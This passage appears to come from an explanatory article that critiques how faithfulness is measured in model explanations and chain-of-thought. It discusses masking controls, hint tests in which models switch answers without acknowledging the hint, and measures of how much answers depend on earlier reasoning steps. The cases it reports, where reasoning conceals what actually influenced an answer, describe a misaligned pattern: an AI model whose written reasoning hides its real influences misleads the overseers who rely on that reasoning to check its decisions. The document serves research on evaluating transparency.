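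A similar control would help with masking scores when any damage to the text changes a model's output. Researchers could mask an equal number of low-ranked words, or replace the top-ranked words with synonyms. A random masking order served as such a control for Zafar and colleagues' untrained classification head.

But the control wouldn't remove the gap between Models A and B. Masking "wonderful" and "moving" lowers Model A's probability by 0.71 and Model B's by 0.27, while masking two neutral words changes neither probability, so subtracting the control leaves both scores unchanged. The control can show that an explanation beats an arbitrary choice of words on each model, but the margin still depends on how close the model is to its decision boundary.

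### Hint tests and the models that resist hints

Hint tests measure whether a model's written reasoning mentions something that influenced its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added hints to exam questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They kept only the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's effect. When the hint was the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its effect in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning.

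This rule gives no credit for changing an answer. When a model resists a hint, that case is left out of its score, and a model that resisted every hint would have no score. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 20.2% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers and 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's, which left roughly 600 and 1,330 cases to score. The models acknowledged the hints in 73.1% and 68.3% of those cases, but the two rates cover different sets of questions and different mixes of hints.

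The mix of hints matters because models acknowledge some kinds more often than others. Across Young's models, the acknowledgment rate was 79.4% for hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key and 35.5% for hints about the model's own supposed earlier answer. Suppose two models both acknowledge 80% of the stolen-key hints that sway them and 35% of the earlier-answer hints that do. If each kind sways the first model 100 times, its overall rate is 57.5%. If the second model is also swayed by 100 earlier-answer hints but by only 20 stolen-key hints, its overall rate is 42.5%, although it acknowledges each kind at the same rate as the first. Resisting the earlier-answer hints instead would raise its overall rate.

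Random switches can also lower the scores of models that resist hints. Chua and Evans found that models changed 1% to 5% of their answers without any hint, while hints usually changed 10% to 30%. Suppose a model would have switched 1% of its answers to the suggested option anyway, and it acknowledges the hint whenever the hint really influenced its answer. It scores 97.5% if it switches 40% of its answers in total, but only 50% if it switches 2%. Researchers could estimate the rate of random switches by replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and they could report how often each model resists hints alongside how often it acknowledges them.

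A response can fail a hint test and still depend on its written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes responses that a hint test classified as unfaithful, replaces all the reasoning with three dots, and counts a changed answer as evidence of faithfulness. This tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, rather than whether the reasoning discloses the hint, but an unchanged answer is again ambiguous.

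Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identify which earlier steps logically support each later step, then measure how much the model's predictions depend on those steps and how much on the rest of the reasoning. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the share of the total dependence that the supporting steps don't explain. Because it is a share, a model that reacts strongly to everything gains no automatic advantage. But the total covers only dependence on earlier steps, so if a model answers straight from the question, the total is close to zero and the share means little. The measure had only a weak and inconsistent link with whether answers were correct, unlike Bentham and colleagues' corrected score, which had a strong one.
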